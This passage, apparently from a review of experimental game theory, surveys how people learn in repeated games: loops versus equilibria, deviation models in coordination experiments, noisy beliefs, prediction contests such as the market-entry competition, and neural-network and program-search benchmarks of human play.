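$$F=\frac{C}{C+n}.$$

A game has an F of 2/3 if it has one equilibrium and one loop in which each player uses two actions. The colour game has a loop and no pure-strategy equilibrium, so its F is 1.

They then generated 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player and simulated six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game. The rules were Bush-Mosteller reinforcement, fictitious play, replicator dynamics, EWA with and without sampling noise, and a version of EWA in which players anticipate their opponent's learning. After they grouped games with the same loops and equilibria, F explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle.

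Loops are common in large games, especially when players' interests conflict. When each player has ten actions and the correlation between their payoffs is −0.7, 97.3 per cent of random games have at least one loop. When each player has 30 actions and payoffs are uncorrelated, 84 per cent have at least one loop and 36 per cent have no pure-strategy equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues concluded that equilibrium is probably an unrealistic assumption for complicated, competitive games. Their conclusion applies to real situations only if those resemble random games, and people may design markets and other institutions to avoid loops.

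The forecast also works better on average than for a particular game or rule. It overstates how often fictitious play fails to settle, because that rule can converge to a mixed-strategy equilibrium, as it does in the colour game. The simulated EWA players gave foregone payoffs full weight, whereas Cason and colleagues estimated a lower weight from their data. When the simulated rules failed to settle, their paths did not closely follow the loops used to predict the failure. Many of these paths were chaotic, although human play in the 1994 median experiment did not show the chaos that the Cournot rule predicted.

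With human players too, the exact Cournot rule often gives the direction in which play moves in games like the unstable Montreal one, but it predicts the next choice poorly. The choice frequencies in that game imply that the rule would have been right about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if players had ignored the opponent's last choice.

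## What deviations from best response look like, since 2016

In some large coordination games, people choose the best response to the last round more than 90 per cent of the time. But a few deviations can move a whole group from one equilibrium to another. Since 2016, experimenters have studied who deviates in such games and when.

### Error models and long-run conventions

Suppose a population repeatedly plays a coordination game and everyone follows the Cournot rule. Once the players settle on an equilibrium, or convention, they stay there. But if enough people deviate at once, another action becomes the best response and the population moves to a different convention. Theorists use the term "stochastically stable" for the conventions where such a population spends nearly all its time as deviations become very rare.

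Which equilibrium the theory selects depends on which deviations are more likely. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) assumed that all deviations are equally likely, while Blume (1993) used the logit rule. Bergin and Lipman (1996) then showed that a suitable error process can select any equilibrium. The theory therefore predicts little without evidence on how people actually deviate.

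In Boylan and El-Gamal's model, errors are equally likely, so every deviation has the same probability, ε/A, where ε is the probability of choosing at random and A is the number of actions. Under the logit rule, a deviation that lowers the expected payoff by c is exp(−λc) times as likely as the best response, where λ is the player's sensitivity to payoffs.

Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) proposed a third possibility, intentional deviations. Players deviate only towards conventions they like at least as much as the one their best response belongs to. If D is the set of actions that meet this condition, including the best response, then

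$$\hat P(a)=\frac{P(a)}{\sum_{b\in D}P(b)} \ \text{ for } a \text{ in } D, \qquad \hat P(a)=0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here P can come from either of the first two rules, so there are four combinations. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (Hwang, Lim and colleagues, 2018) completed the theory for contract games. In these games, a member of one population meets a member of another, each proposes a division, and both earn nothing unless they propose the same one. Suppose the second player can get 9 − t²/4 when the first gets t. The table shows the long-run convention under each combination, for large populations and finely graded divisions.

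| Deviations | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely, any demand | 3.71 | 5.56 |
| Equally likely, only higher demands | 3.46 | 6.00 |
| Logit, any demand | 3.97 | 5.05 |
| Logit, only higher demands | 4.32 | 4.32 |

Differences in what players lose by deviating explain the last row. When people demand only slightly more than they now get, about half of one population must deviate before the other population's best response changes, whatever the convention. But a player who deviates alone loses everything they receive under the convention, so under the logit rule the players who receive least deviate most often. The most durable convention therefore gives the poorer side as much as possible, which means equal payoffs.

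### Deviations on a network

*A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) and *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) analysed the same experiments in Zurich. Computers linked each person in a group of 20 to four others in a circular network. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue and earned one unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Half the players also earned a bonus for choosing red, and the other half for choosing blue. The bonus was one unit in some groups and three in others.

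Players knew their own payoff rule and saw their neighbours' last choices. They did not know their neighbours' preferred colours or payoffs, the shape of the network or the number of rounds. This was enough information to follow the Cournot rule but too little for most other strategies.

Mäs and Nax found that 96 per cent of choices were best responses. People deviated less often when deviating reduced their payoff more, though deviations continued to occur. Deviation rates also varied with people's recent payoffs, in ways that suggested trial and error. Some people deviated more than others, but there was little evidence that deviations clustered in time or in parts of the network.

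Mäs and Helbing estimated a logit precision of 1.5 per unit of payoff. At that precision, a player deviates from best response 18 per cent of the time when doing so would lower their payoff by one unit, but only about 1 per cent of the time when it would lower it by three.

These rare deviations determined the outcome in some groups. In the first network, each player had two neighbours who preferred red and two who preferred blue. With a bonus of one, a player whose neighbours all choose their own preferred colours earns 3 from choosing his or her preferred colour and 2 from choosing the other. The exact Cournot rule therefore predicts that everyone will stick with their preferred colour. But if one neighbour with the same preference switches, the payoffs become 2 and 3, and the rule predicts that the player will switch too. Two deviations in the right places can make this switching spread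 around the whole circle.

All three groups with this bonus quickly agreed on one colour and kept it. With a bonus of three, one neighbour's switch does not change the best response, and all three groups kept a mixture of colours. The logit rule predicts both outcomes, but the exact rule predicts only the second. The exact rule failed for the groups with the smaller bonus even when Mäs and Helbing started it from the players' actual first choices, which were not always their preferred colours. If each of the 20 players follows the exact rule 96 per cent of the time and they deviate independently, all of them follow it in only about 44 per cent of rounds.

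The second network linked people only to those with the opposite preference. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, nobody matches any neighbour, so under the Cournot rule everyone switches and again fails to match. With a bonus of one, both the exact rule and the logit rule predict that players will keep swapping colours for the whole session. Instead, all three groups soon agreed on one colour. Players could see their neighbours alternating, so they had little reason to expect those neighbours to repeat their last choices. Random noise could not account for these deviations, even with the right sensitivity to lost payoffs.

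The explanation of how a colour spreads also assumes that people respond to a deviation as they would to any other choice. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* (Frey, Corten and Buskens, 2012) casts doubt on whether noise favours the less risky convention, based on how people reacted to deviations from an established equilibrium.

### Two groups with opposing preferences

In the minimum-effort game, all the usual error models predict that a large group will move towards low effort, so a fall in effort is not evidence for one model over another. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, therefore chose a game in which two groups prefer different conventions. In each of twelve sessions in Hong Kong, 20 people chose between actions a and b for 200 rounds. Each person's payoff depended on how many of the other 19 had chosen the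 same action.

The first version had 11 people in Group A and 9 in Group B. A member of Group A earned 57 points times the share of others choosing a, or 43 times the share choosing b. For Group B, the figures were 33 and 67. The instructions described both groups' payoffs. After each round, players saw how many people had chosen each action and their own earnings. Two other versions had different group sizes and payoffs.

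More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses to the previous round. The deviation rate was 10.8 per cent in the first version, 5.7 per cent in the second and 6.4 per cent in the third. If everyone had followed the rule exactly, each session would have reached one equilibrium by the second round and stayed there. Instead, the groups crossed from one equilibrium's territory to another's between 5 and 27 times per session.

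The next table shows how often each group deviated, in per cent, depending on which action was its best response.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response a, Group A | 2.3 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| Best response a, Group B | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.8 |
| Best response b, Group A | 15.8 | 78.6 | 12.6 |
| Best response b, Group B | 9.4 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

In every comparison, people deviated more often when the best response was the action their group liked less. The 78.6 per cent figure is probably based on few choices, because play in Game 2 converged on action a. Lim and Neary interpreted the pattern as evidence that people deviated intentionally, and some subjects wrote afterwards that they had deviated to signal their unhappiness.

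However, the logit rule predicts the same pattern when a convention is established. If everyone in Game 1 plays a, a member of Group A who deviates loses 57 points and a member of Group B only 33. If everyone plays b, the losses are 43 and 67 respectively. In all three games, the group that dislikes the convention also loses less by deviating from it.

The stronger evidence against the logit rule came from a regression that estimated separate effects for the best-response payoff and the payoff from deviating. Under the logit rule with two actions, only the difference between these payoffs matters, so raising the payoff from deviating by one point should increase deviations exactly as much as lowering the best-response payoff by one point. With all the games combined, deviations fell significantly as the best-response payoff rose, but the payoff from deviating had almost no effect. No session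 showed significant effects for both payoffs in the directions that the logit rule requires.

The evidence for this result is limited. The effect of the best-response payoff was significant in only four of the twelve sessions, three of them in Game 3. The two payoffs are also hard to separate, because both depend on the same number of people. For Group A in Game 1, each extra point from a comes with a loss of about 0.75 points from b. Within one group and for one best response, a researcher therefore cannot tell which change people react to. The estimates rely instead on comparisons between groups, games and best responses, which may differ for other reasons.

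Deviations also became less common over the session and tended to come in runs. People deviated 46 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the game, if they had deviated in the previous round, but only 3 to 4 per cent of the time if they had chosen a best response. Such runs could come from deliberate signalling or from a few people who hardly ever follow the rule, but not from independent mistakes that everyone makes at the same rate.

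None of the error models fully explains how these groups played. The table compares the action each model predicts everyone will play in the long run with the action on which play converged, according to Lim and Neary.

| | Equally likely errors | Logit errors | Intentional errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | b | b | b | b |
| Game 2 | a | a | b | a |
| Game 3 | a | b | b | a |

The model that assumes all errors are equally likely correctly predicts the outcome in all three games, although people's errors were plainly not equally likely. This only weakly supports the model, because its predictions are for extremely rare errors over an unlimited time, and the sessions lasted only 200 rounds.

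Differences in design may explain why the Hong Kong and Zurich results disagree. Players in Hong Kong knew that the other group wanted a different outcome and saw how everyone had chosen, so they had a reason to protest and a way to be noticed. Players in Zurich could influence only four neighbours, whose preferences they did not know. Deviating in Zurich also often reduced a player's payoff by just one unit, so there were many deviations with small losses to compare with those with large losses. In Hong Kong, each group had 40 possible payoff levels, but established conventions would have produced only a few of them most of the time.

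### Asking for more in contract games

With only two actions, a player has one way to deviate, so a deliberate attempt to get more can look the same as a slip. Hwang, Lim, Neary and colleagues used a contract game with five actions, each a proposed division. In each of five sessions, two populations of ten played for 200 rounds, and a player who had the chance to revise could propose any of the five divisions. Players saw how often the other population had proposed each division but never learned the other population's payoffs, so they could not deliberately aim for an equal or otherwise familiar split.

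More than 90 per cent of choices were best responses. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 (83 per cent) were demands for more than the best response would pay if the other side agreed. If people had picked at random among the other four actions, the share would have been about 62 per cent, because a player on a poor convention has more ways to ask for more than to ask for less.

The excess came from players whose best response paid them relatively little. Among those whose best response was near the top of their own range, about 30 per cent of deviations in one population and 55 per cent in the other were higher demands, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Only the 55 per cent figure was significantly above chance. If people in this experiment also deviated in runs, their choices were not independent and the significance tests overstate the evidence.

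Players in both populations deviated more often when the best response paid less, whether the deviation meant asking for more or for less. The deviation rate was 11 per cent for players on the worse side of a convention and 2 or 3 per cent for those on the better side. Hwang and colleagues concluded that deviations were intentional and sensitive to payoffs, a combination that in theory leads to equal payoffs in the long run, but the sessions were too short to test this prediction. Three sessions settled on the division with the largest product of the two payoffs, and only one on the equal division. In three pilot sessions where players could see both sides' payoffs, everyone agreed on equal payoffs within a few rounds, probably because the equal split was a familiar norm.

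### Noise in beliefs and noise in choices

In all these experiments, researchers assumed that people expected the others to repeat their last choices, so a deviation could be an exact best response to a different belief, as in Crawford's model of the minimum-effort game. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, tried to separate noisy beliefs from noisy choices by asking people for their beliefs about the same game several times. Nyarko and Schotter had also collected beliefs in every round, but their students saw new results each time and so had reason to change their beliefs.

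The games had the following payoffs, with X set at 1, 2, 5, 10, 40 or 80.

| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays Up** | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| **Player 1 plays Down** | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

Each point was worth a one per cent chance of winning 10 dollars. In equilibrium, Player 1 plays Up half the time whatever X is, and Player 2 plays Left with probability 20/(20 + X).

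The main treatment had 110 students. In the first part, they only made choices. In the second part, before each choice, they stated the probability that a randomly selected opponent had chosen a particular action in the first part. Each game came up five times in the second part, mixed in with others. The opponents' choices were already fixed and students received no feedback until the end, so new information could not explain a change in a student's beliefs. The payment method rewarded honest forecasts whatever a student's attitude to risk.

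Most students' beliefs changed anyway. The highest and lowest of a student's five forecasts for the same game differed on average by 25 percentage points for Player 1 and 21 for Player 2. Removing any steady trend reduced these figures only to 21 and 18. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain all the variation, because changes in a student's forecast helped predict what that student then chose.

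Variable beliefs can make exact best responses look noisy. Player 2's best response is Left if the probability of Up is below 50 per cent and Right if it is above. A student who puts that probability at 45 per cent one time and 55 per cent the next will switch from Left to Right, even though both choices are best responses to the student's beliefs at the time.

But the choices were noisy too. Player 1 chose a best response to the stated belief 64 per cent of the time, and Player 2 85 per cent. To compare the two kinds of noise, Friedman and Ward predicted how often each student would choose each action with only one kind present. In the first calculation, students always held their median belief but chose noisily. In the second, their beliefs varied as reported but they always chose a best response. The table shows the average errors of these predictions in percentage points.

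| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices only | 11 | 13 |
| Noisy beliefs only | 11 | 16 |
| Random choice | 36 | 41 |

Four of the Player 2 students almost always chose the opposite of their best response, perhaps because they were confused. Without these four students, noisy beliefs did slightly better than noisy choices over both roles. In the 2025 version of the paper, Friedman and Ward still describe the two kinds of noise as equally important.

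Students in the Player 2 role also based their choices on how strongly they held a belief. Even when forecasts were at least 30 points from 50 per cent, a one-point change in the forecast moved the probability of an action by 0.5 to 0.6 points. A constant error rate predicts no change in that range, because the best response stays the same. For a given belief, they also chose the better action more often than not.

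The main violation was that players held inaccurate beliefs about how often opponents would choose each action, although they correctly predicted which way opponents' behaviour would change with X. Player 2 students greatly overestimated X's influence on Player 1, whose choices stayed fairly close to even. The 2019 version also reported that, for some ranges of belief, Player 1 students chose the better action less than half the time. In those ranges, the better action was also more likely to pay nothing. Students may have preferred the other action if they valued each extra point less than the one before, so later versions allow for this.

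The source of the noise matters for predictions. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) develops an equilibrium model in which people choose exact best responses to noisy beliefs. Its predictions are often similar to those of quantal response equilibrium, but they never include dominated actions and do not change when all payoffs double. Mookherjee and Sopher's students did choose dominated actions, so noisy beliefs cannot fully explain deviations from best response.

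Noise may also depend on the other games people play. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, tested the idea that people adapt their limited mental resources to the range of payoffs they expect. Subjects coordinated more often when the experimenters drew payoffs from a narrower range. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this kind of noise. If they are right, a precision estimated in one experiment may not carry over to another, even for the same game.

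### Why hit rates differ between games

The same way of responding to payoffs could produce both the hit rates above 90 per cent and the Cournot rule's poor record in games with mixed-strategy equilibria, such as the unstable Montreal game.

In Lim and Neary's first game, a member of Group A earns 57 points from playing a and nothing from playing b when everyone else plays a, and a remains the best response until many others switch. In the colour game, the best response changes whenever beliefs cross 0.4, and the payoffs are nearly equal around that point. Under the logit rule with a precision of 1, a Row player whose belief lies between 0.3 and 0.5 chooses the best response at most 62 per cent of the time. On the Zurich network, the estimated precision implies that players choose the best response 99 per cent of the time when deviating lowers the payoff by three units.

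A high hit rate in a stable game is also weak evidence that people follow the Cournot rule. Once a group has kept to one convention for many rounds, fictitious play and repeating one's last choice both lead to the same action as the Cournot rule. The experimenters also made other rules harder to use. In Hong Kong, the screen showed only the previous round, and players had ten seconds for most decisions.

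## Predicting new players and new games, 2007 to 2026

With enough data, researchers can reject every rule described so far, including the noisy ones. A rejected rule may still predict better than any available alternative, as O'Neill had argued about equilibrium. Several groups therefore began to measure how well a model predicts people and games that were not used to fit it.

### The equivalent number of observations

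Mean squared error alone does not show whether a model is useful, so Erev and colleagues compared each model with a simple alternative. They watched some pairs play a game and predicted that a new pair would choose as those pairs did on average. A model's equivalent number of observations (ENO) is the number of pairs a researcher would have to watch for this prediction to be as accurate as the model's.

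Suppose we want to predict how often a new player will choose action A. Let S² be the variance of that frequency between players in the same position of the same game. Even someone who knew the true average would have an expected squared error of S². The average of m observed players is only an estimate of the true average, which raises the expected error to S² + S²/m. If M is the model's mean squared error, the two forecasts are equally accurate when S² + S²/m = M. Solving for m gives

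$$\text{ENO}=\frac{S^2}{M-S^2}.$$

For example, if the standard deviation between players is 20 percentage points, S² is 0.04. If the model's forecast is 5 points away from the true average, M is 0.04 + 0.0025, and the ENO is 0.04/0.0025, or 16. The ENO falls to 4 if the forecast is 10 points off, and to 1 if it is 20 points off.

A researcher who has observed m pairs can also combine their average with the model's forecast, giving the model a weight of about ENO/(ENO + m). With an ENO of 16 and four observed pairs, the model's weight is about 80 per cent.

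The ENO depends on the players as well as on the model. If everyone behaves alike, watching one pair is almost enough to predict the others, so even an accurate model has a low ENO.

### Forty randomly drawn games

Erev and colleagues drew 40 games at random, unlike Erev and Roth in 1998. In each game, two players had two actions each, and each cell of the table gave the probability that Row would win 4 cents; otherwise, Column won. The researchers drew these probabilities at random and kept only games whose single equilibrium was fully mixed.

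Each pair knew the probabilities and played one game together for 500 rounds. The researchers estimated the models' parameters from 30 games, each played by one pair, and tested the models on ten others, each played by nine pairs in Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh. The table shows the ENO of each model's forecasts of average choices.

| Model | All 500 rounds | First 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
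| Equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Impulse balance | 6.8 | 4.7 | 31.1 |
| Reinforcement | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Reinforcement, normalised | 14.0 | 37.8 | 25.2 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 8.9 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Stochastic fictitious play, normalised | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
| EWA | 8.7 | 7.0 | 15.4 |

In the normalised models, precision falls when payoffs vary more. Impulse balance is a static model that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura designed for experienced players.

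For the first 100 rounds, watching a single pair gave a better forecast than equilibrium. By the last 100 rounds, equilibrium was better than one pair but worse than two. In the formula, the square root of M − S² estimates how far a forecast was from the true averages. By this estimate, equilibrium missed by about 21 percentage points in the first 100 rounds and about 17 at the end. Basic reinforcement missed by about 3 points in the first 100 rounds.

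The differences between the learning models are much less certain. ENOs of 107 and 13 correspond to nearly equal typical errors, 19.7 and 20.3 percentage points. Most of the error comes from differences between players, which none of the models tried to predict. When M is close to S², a tiny change in M changes the ENO enormously, and the test included only ten games. The ranking also changes during a session, with reinforcement ahead early and normalised fictitious play ahead late.

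EWA had five parameters, compared with two for each of the other learning models. It fitted the 30 games best, but over the whole session it predicted the ten new games slightly worse than three of the four simpler models. Normalised fictitious play still had an ENO of 9.9 over all 500 rounds when its parameters came from an earlier study of people choosing without an opponent, so some of what these models capture also applies to quite different tasks.

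### A contest in market-entry games

All these forecasts concerned averages, and the same small group of researchers had chosen which models to compare. In *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games* (2010), Erev, Ert and Roth invited anyone to submit a model and scored each one partly on how well it predicted how often players switched between actions.

In each game, four people decided in every round whether to enter a market. With E entrants, each entrant earned

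$$10-kE+G ,$$

where k was a number from 2 to 7 and G was the result of a gamble that averaged about zero. Staying out paid a smaller random amount, also zero on average. With k at 4, two entrants earn 2 each on average and three lose 2 each, so in a pure-strategy equilibrium exactly two people enter.

The organisers drew 40 games at random, and 120 students at Harvard each played ten of them for 50 rounds per game. The students never saw the payoff rule. After each round they learned what their choice had paid and what the other choice would have paid. The organisers published these data in April 2010. They planned a second experiment for the following month, with 40 new games, and promised to withhold its results until after the submission deadline.

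Entrants to the contest had to predict the entry rate, the average payoff and the rate of switching, separately for the first and last 25 rounds. The organisers divided the squared error for each statistic by its sampling variance and averaged the six results. A model that predicted the true averages exactly would score about 1 on new data, and higher scores are worse. The table shows how well the organisers' own models fitted the first 40 games, using the figures published before a correction in July 2010.

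| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Pure-strategy equilibrium | 36.7 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 22.5 |
| Reinforcement | 11.1 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 7.6 |
| EWA | 6.6 |
| Reinforcement, normalised | 5.2 |
| Stochastic fictitious play, normalised | 3.7 |
| Small samples | 2.9 |
| Small samples with inertia and surprise | 1.5 |

The students' choices show why inertia helps. They repeated their last choice in 75 per cent of rounds. In the last 25 rounds of each game, they chose the action that would have paid more in the previous round only 67 per cent of the time. This is roughly how often the Cournot rule would have predicted their choices correctly, since the payoff from the action they had not chosen already reflected what the others had done. Always predicting a repeat of the last choice, regardless of payoffs, would have been right more often.

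The most recent round influenced choices only slightly more than earlier rounds did. Choices matched the better action of the last round 67.4 per cent of the time, and they matched the better action of any single round from 2 to 12 rounds back about 65 to 66 per cent of the time. Weighted fictitious play fits this pattern poorly, because the weight it gives a round falls by the same proportion with each later round.

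### Small samples, inertia and surprise

In I-SAW, the best of the organisers' models, a player chooses in one of three ways. Occasionally the player explores, entering with a fixed probability of about two thirds. Otherwise the player either repeats the last choice or picks whichever of the two actions has the higher estimated value.

That estimate is a weighted average of the action's average payoff over all past rounds and its average payoff over a sample of one, two or three past rounds. The player draws the sample at random, with some extra chance of drawing the latest round. Two players with identical histories can therefore make different choices, although each picks the action that looks best to them.

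Relying on small samples also explains why people neglect rare events. In two of the 40 games, k was 6 and entrants earned about 10 − 6E on average. The gamble in the first game paid 20 with probability 0.82 and lost 90 otherwise, while the gamble in the second paid 90 with probability 0.10 and lost 10 otherwise. In symmetric equilibrium, players would enter 22 per cent of the time in both games. In the last 25 rounds, students entered 55 per cent of the time in the first game and 27 per cent in the second. About 55 per cent of random three-round samples from the first game contain no large loss, and entry nearly always looks attractive in those samples.

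Surprise affects the chance of repeating. After each round, the model measures a gap, which is how far the two actions' payoffs were from the previous round's payoffs and from their own averages. Then

$$\text{Surprise}=\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{gap}+\text{average gap}}, \qquad P(\text{inertia})=\pi^{\,\text{Surprise}},$$

provided the player does not explore. The parameter π differs between players. For a player with π = 0.2, the probability of inertia is 1 when nothing has changed, 0.45 after a gap of average size, and 0.30 after a gap three times the average.

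Adding inertia and surprise to the small-sample model reduced its error for switching in the last 25 rounds from 4.9 to 1.1. The organisers chose I-SAW's parameters to fit both these games and 20 individual decision tasks, so the better fit does not come from tuning to the games alone.

*Results of Games 1st choice prediction competition* (2010), the organisers' announcement, reports 25 submissions from 22 teams. The winners were Chen, Liu and colleagues from National Taiwan University. Their paper, *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games* (2011), describes their model as I-SAW with one change: players draw their small sample from only the last six rounds, though they keep a general impression of the whole history. On the 40 new games, the model scored 1.02, compared with 1.17 for I-SAW, when the team estimated both models on the first 40.

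The memory limit itself is less certain than the winning model's predictive success. When Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated both models on the second set of games and used them to predict the first, the models scored 1.609 and 1.623, and the best-fitting limit rose from six rounds to eight. Most of the predictive accuracy came from features that the two models share.

The organisers concluded that models based on small samples have a large advantage over those based on running averages, such as reinforcement learning and fictitious play. The evidence is good in the contest's own setting, but players there had no payoff table and most of the gambles were large. In two games with gambles of at most 8 points either way, players entered 55 to 58 per cent of the time, against an equilibrium prediction of 50 per cent. In the random constant-sum games, where players knew the probabilities of winning,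 models based on running averages came within a few points of average behaviour.

In *A Loser Can Be a Winner*, the runners-up, Gonzalez, Dutt and Lejarraga (2011), questioned how hard the test was. They had submitted two versions of a model in which players recall past outcomes, with recent and frequent ones easier to recall. One version used the same three parameters for all four players in a group, while the other gave each player separate values, making twelve parameters. The twelve-parameter version won the runner-up prize with a score of 1.08. The three-parameter version scored 1.22 and came eleventh.

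Gonzalez and colleagues then applied both versions, with the same parameter values, to 120 problems from an earlier contest in which individuals chose between a safe and a risky option. This time the smaller version predicted better, with a total error of 0.021 against 0.025. They argued that extra parameters had not hurt predictions in the market-entry contest because the old and new games came from the same random procedure and the players from the same pool. The reversal is small, but they are right that new games of a familiar type are easier to predict than a different type of game.

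### Neural networks as a benchmark

A contest ranks the models people have thought of, but it doesn't show how much better an unknown model could do. Researchers can estimate this with a neural network, a flexible formula with many weights that a computer adjusts to fit the data. If a network predicts new players much better than a simple rule, the rule misses regularities in how they play. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used machine learning this way when they predicted cooperation.

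Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, tested whether neural networks could predict each player's next choice in new games. Their data came from Selten and Chmura's experiments with twelve games, each with two actions per player and only a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Dropping the first and last ten rounds of each session left 155,520 choices. They trained each network on eleven games and tested it on the twelfth, giving it the last 20 choices of both players but not the payoffs.

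Ordinary feed-forward networks and convolutional networks, which detect short patterns in a sequence, outperformed stochastic learning models and equilibrium on accuracy, log-likelihood and economic value. One version of the convolutional network predicted correctly 79.5 per cent of the time, with an average log-likelihood of −0.42 per choice, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. A network can detect a pattern such as regular alternation, unlike the familiar learning models, whose forecasts move in small steps.

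A recurrent network, which reads the choices in order and keeps a running internal state, was right only 74.5 per cent of the time and scored −0.52, about as good as a rule based on inertia. A network's score is therefore only a lower bound on how predictable people's behaviour is. When a simple rule matches a network, the rule may have captured all the structure there is, or the network may have been a poor one.

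Adding information about payoffs improved the forecasts when the networks were given only a few past rounds, but not when they were given 20. A best-response rule can't be stated without payoffs, yet the networks could predict most choices from earlier choices alone. Those earlier choices already reflected the payoffs, so this result doesn't show that players ignored them. Twenty rounds may also be enough for a network to detect a player's lasting habits, which would help it predict choices even if the player learned nothing.

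### Searching for short programs

A neural network that predicts well has thousands of weights but no readable rule. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to get accuracy and a readable rule by having a computer search for short programs that predict people's choices.

The data came from an experiment by Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer opponents. People gained 3 points for a win, lost 1 for a loss, and scored nothing for a tie. Seven opponents followed a fixed pattern in 90 per cent of rounds. The other eight looked for patterns in the person's moves and played to beat the move they predicted. The instructions told people that their opponent's strategy was fixed, but not what it was.

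Some simple rules do poorly against these opponents. One opponent cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors in that order. A player who follows the Cournot rule answers Rock with Paper just as the opponent moves to Paper, and so ties about nine rounds in ten. Ordinary fictitious play also gains little, because the opponent uses each move about equally often. People did much better than chance against the simplest patterns, but no better than chance against the three most complicated fixed patterns.

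The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. It started with a program that gives each move a probability of one third. The language model proposed changes, and a computer fitted up to ten parameters of each new program to the choices. The computer then scored each program on how well the program predicted choices left out of the fit and how easy its code was to understand. High-scoring programs became the starting points for further changes.

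Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues ran the search on half of the games and tested the resulting programs on the other half. On the human data, the best program predicted significantly better than a variant of EWA and about as well as a recurrent neural network. Its similar accuracy to the network suggests that the program captures nearly all the patterns a flexible model could learn, although Kolumbus and Noti's results show that recurrent networks can be weak benchmarks.

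The advantage over EWA is less informative. The EWA variant tested kept separate attractions for each of the 81 possible records of the last two rounds. In a 300-round game, each record comes up fewer than four times on average, so most of the attractions are based on little experience. The comparison did not include ordinary EWA, which has one attraction per move.

Many programs of different lengths predicted almost equally well, so the researchers looked for the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best. For humans, this program has three main parts. The first is a table of learned values for each move, which depend on the player's own previous move and on what the opponent has been doing. The second is a running record of how often the opponent has used each move:

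$$b_{t+1}(s)=(1-\alpha_t)\,b_t(s)+\alpha_t\,\mathbf{1}[s_t=s].$$

With a constant α, this is the belief update in weighted fictitious play after many rounds, with γ = 1 − α. In the program, α is larger after rounds whose result mattered more to the player. The third part is a tendency to repeat the last move.

The program uses the record of the opponent's moves to decide how much each learned value should count, not to calculate a best response. For example, against the opponent that moves from Rock to Paper to Scissors, a player who has just beaten Rock with Paper will usually win next with Scissors. The value of Scissors after Paper therefore rises, even though the opponent's overall frequencies are not useful. Only the payoff a player received changes the values, so forgone payoffs have no direct effect.

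Surprise matters here too. If e is the difference between the payoff received and the value the program had learned to expect, precision in the next round is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda\,e^{-\kappa|e_t|}.$$

With κ = 0.5, an error of 1 lowers precision by 39 per cent, which weakens both the learned values and the tendency to repeat. In I-SAW, players are also less likely to repeat a choice after a surprising payoff, although the contest used different games and its players did not play against programs.

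The agreement is only partly independent evidence. The language model was trained on a wide range of research literature and instructed to act as an expert in behavioural game theory, so it was likely to propose ideas that economists and psychologists already used. The makeup of the good programs is more persuasive, since nearly all of them contained learned values and most contained a record of the opponent's moves. Programs without these ideas were also available to the search, but they mostly predicted worse.

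Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues also found that three leading language models won more often than people did, and that the programs fitted to those models tracked how an opponent's next move depended on earlier ones.

They describe the human program as a hypothesis about how people choose, supported by its predictions, and do not claim that people carry out its steps. The hypothesis rests on one game with three symmetric actions. Playing against computer opponents with patterns to discover may encourage people to look for patterns more than they would against human opponents.

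The program also describes an average player. Most people played only one game, so the researchers fitted one set of parameters to everyone. Because of the pooling bias that Wilcox described, part of the tendency to repeat may come from lasting differences between people, such as some players' preference for Rock.
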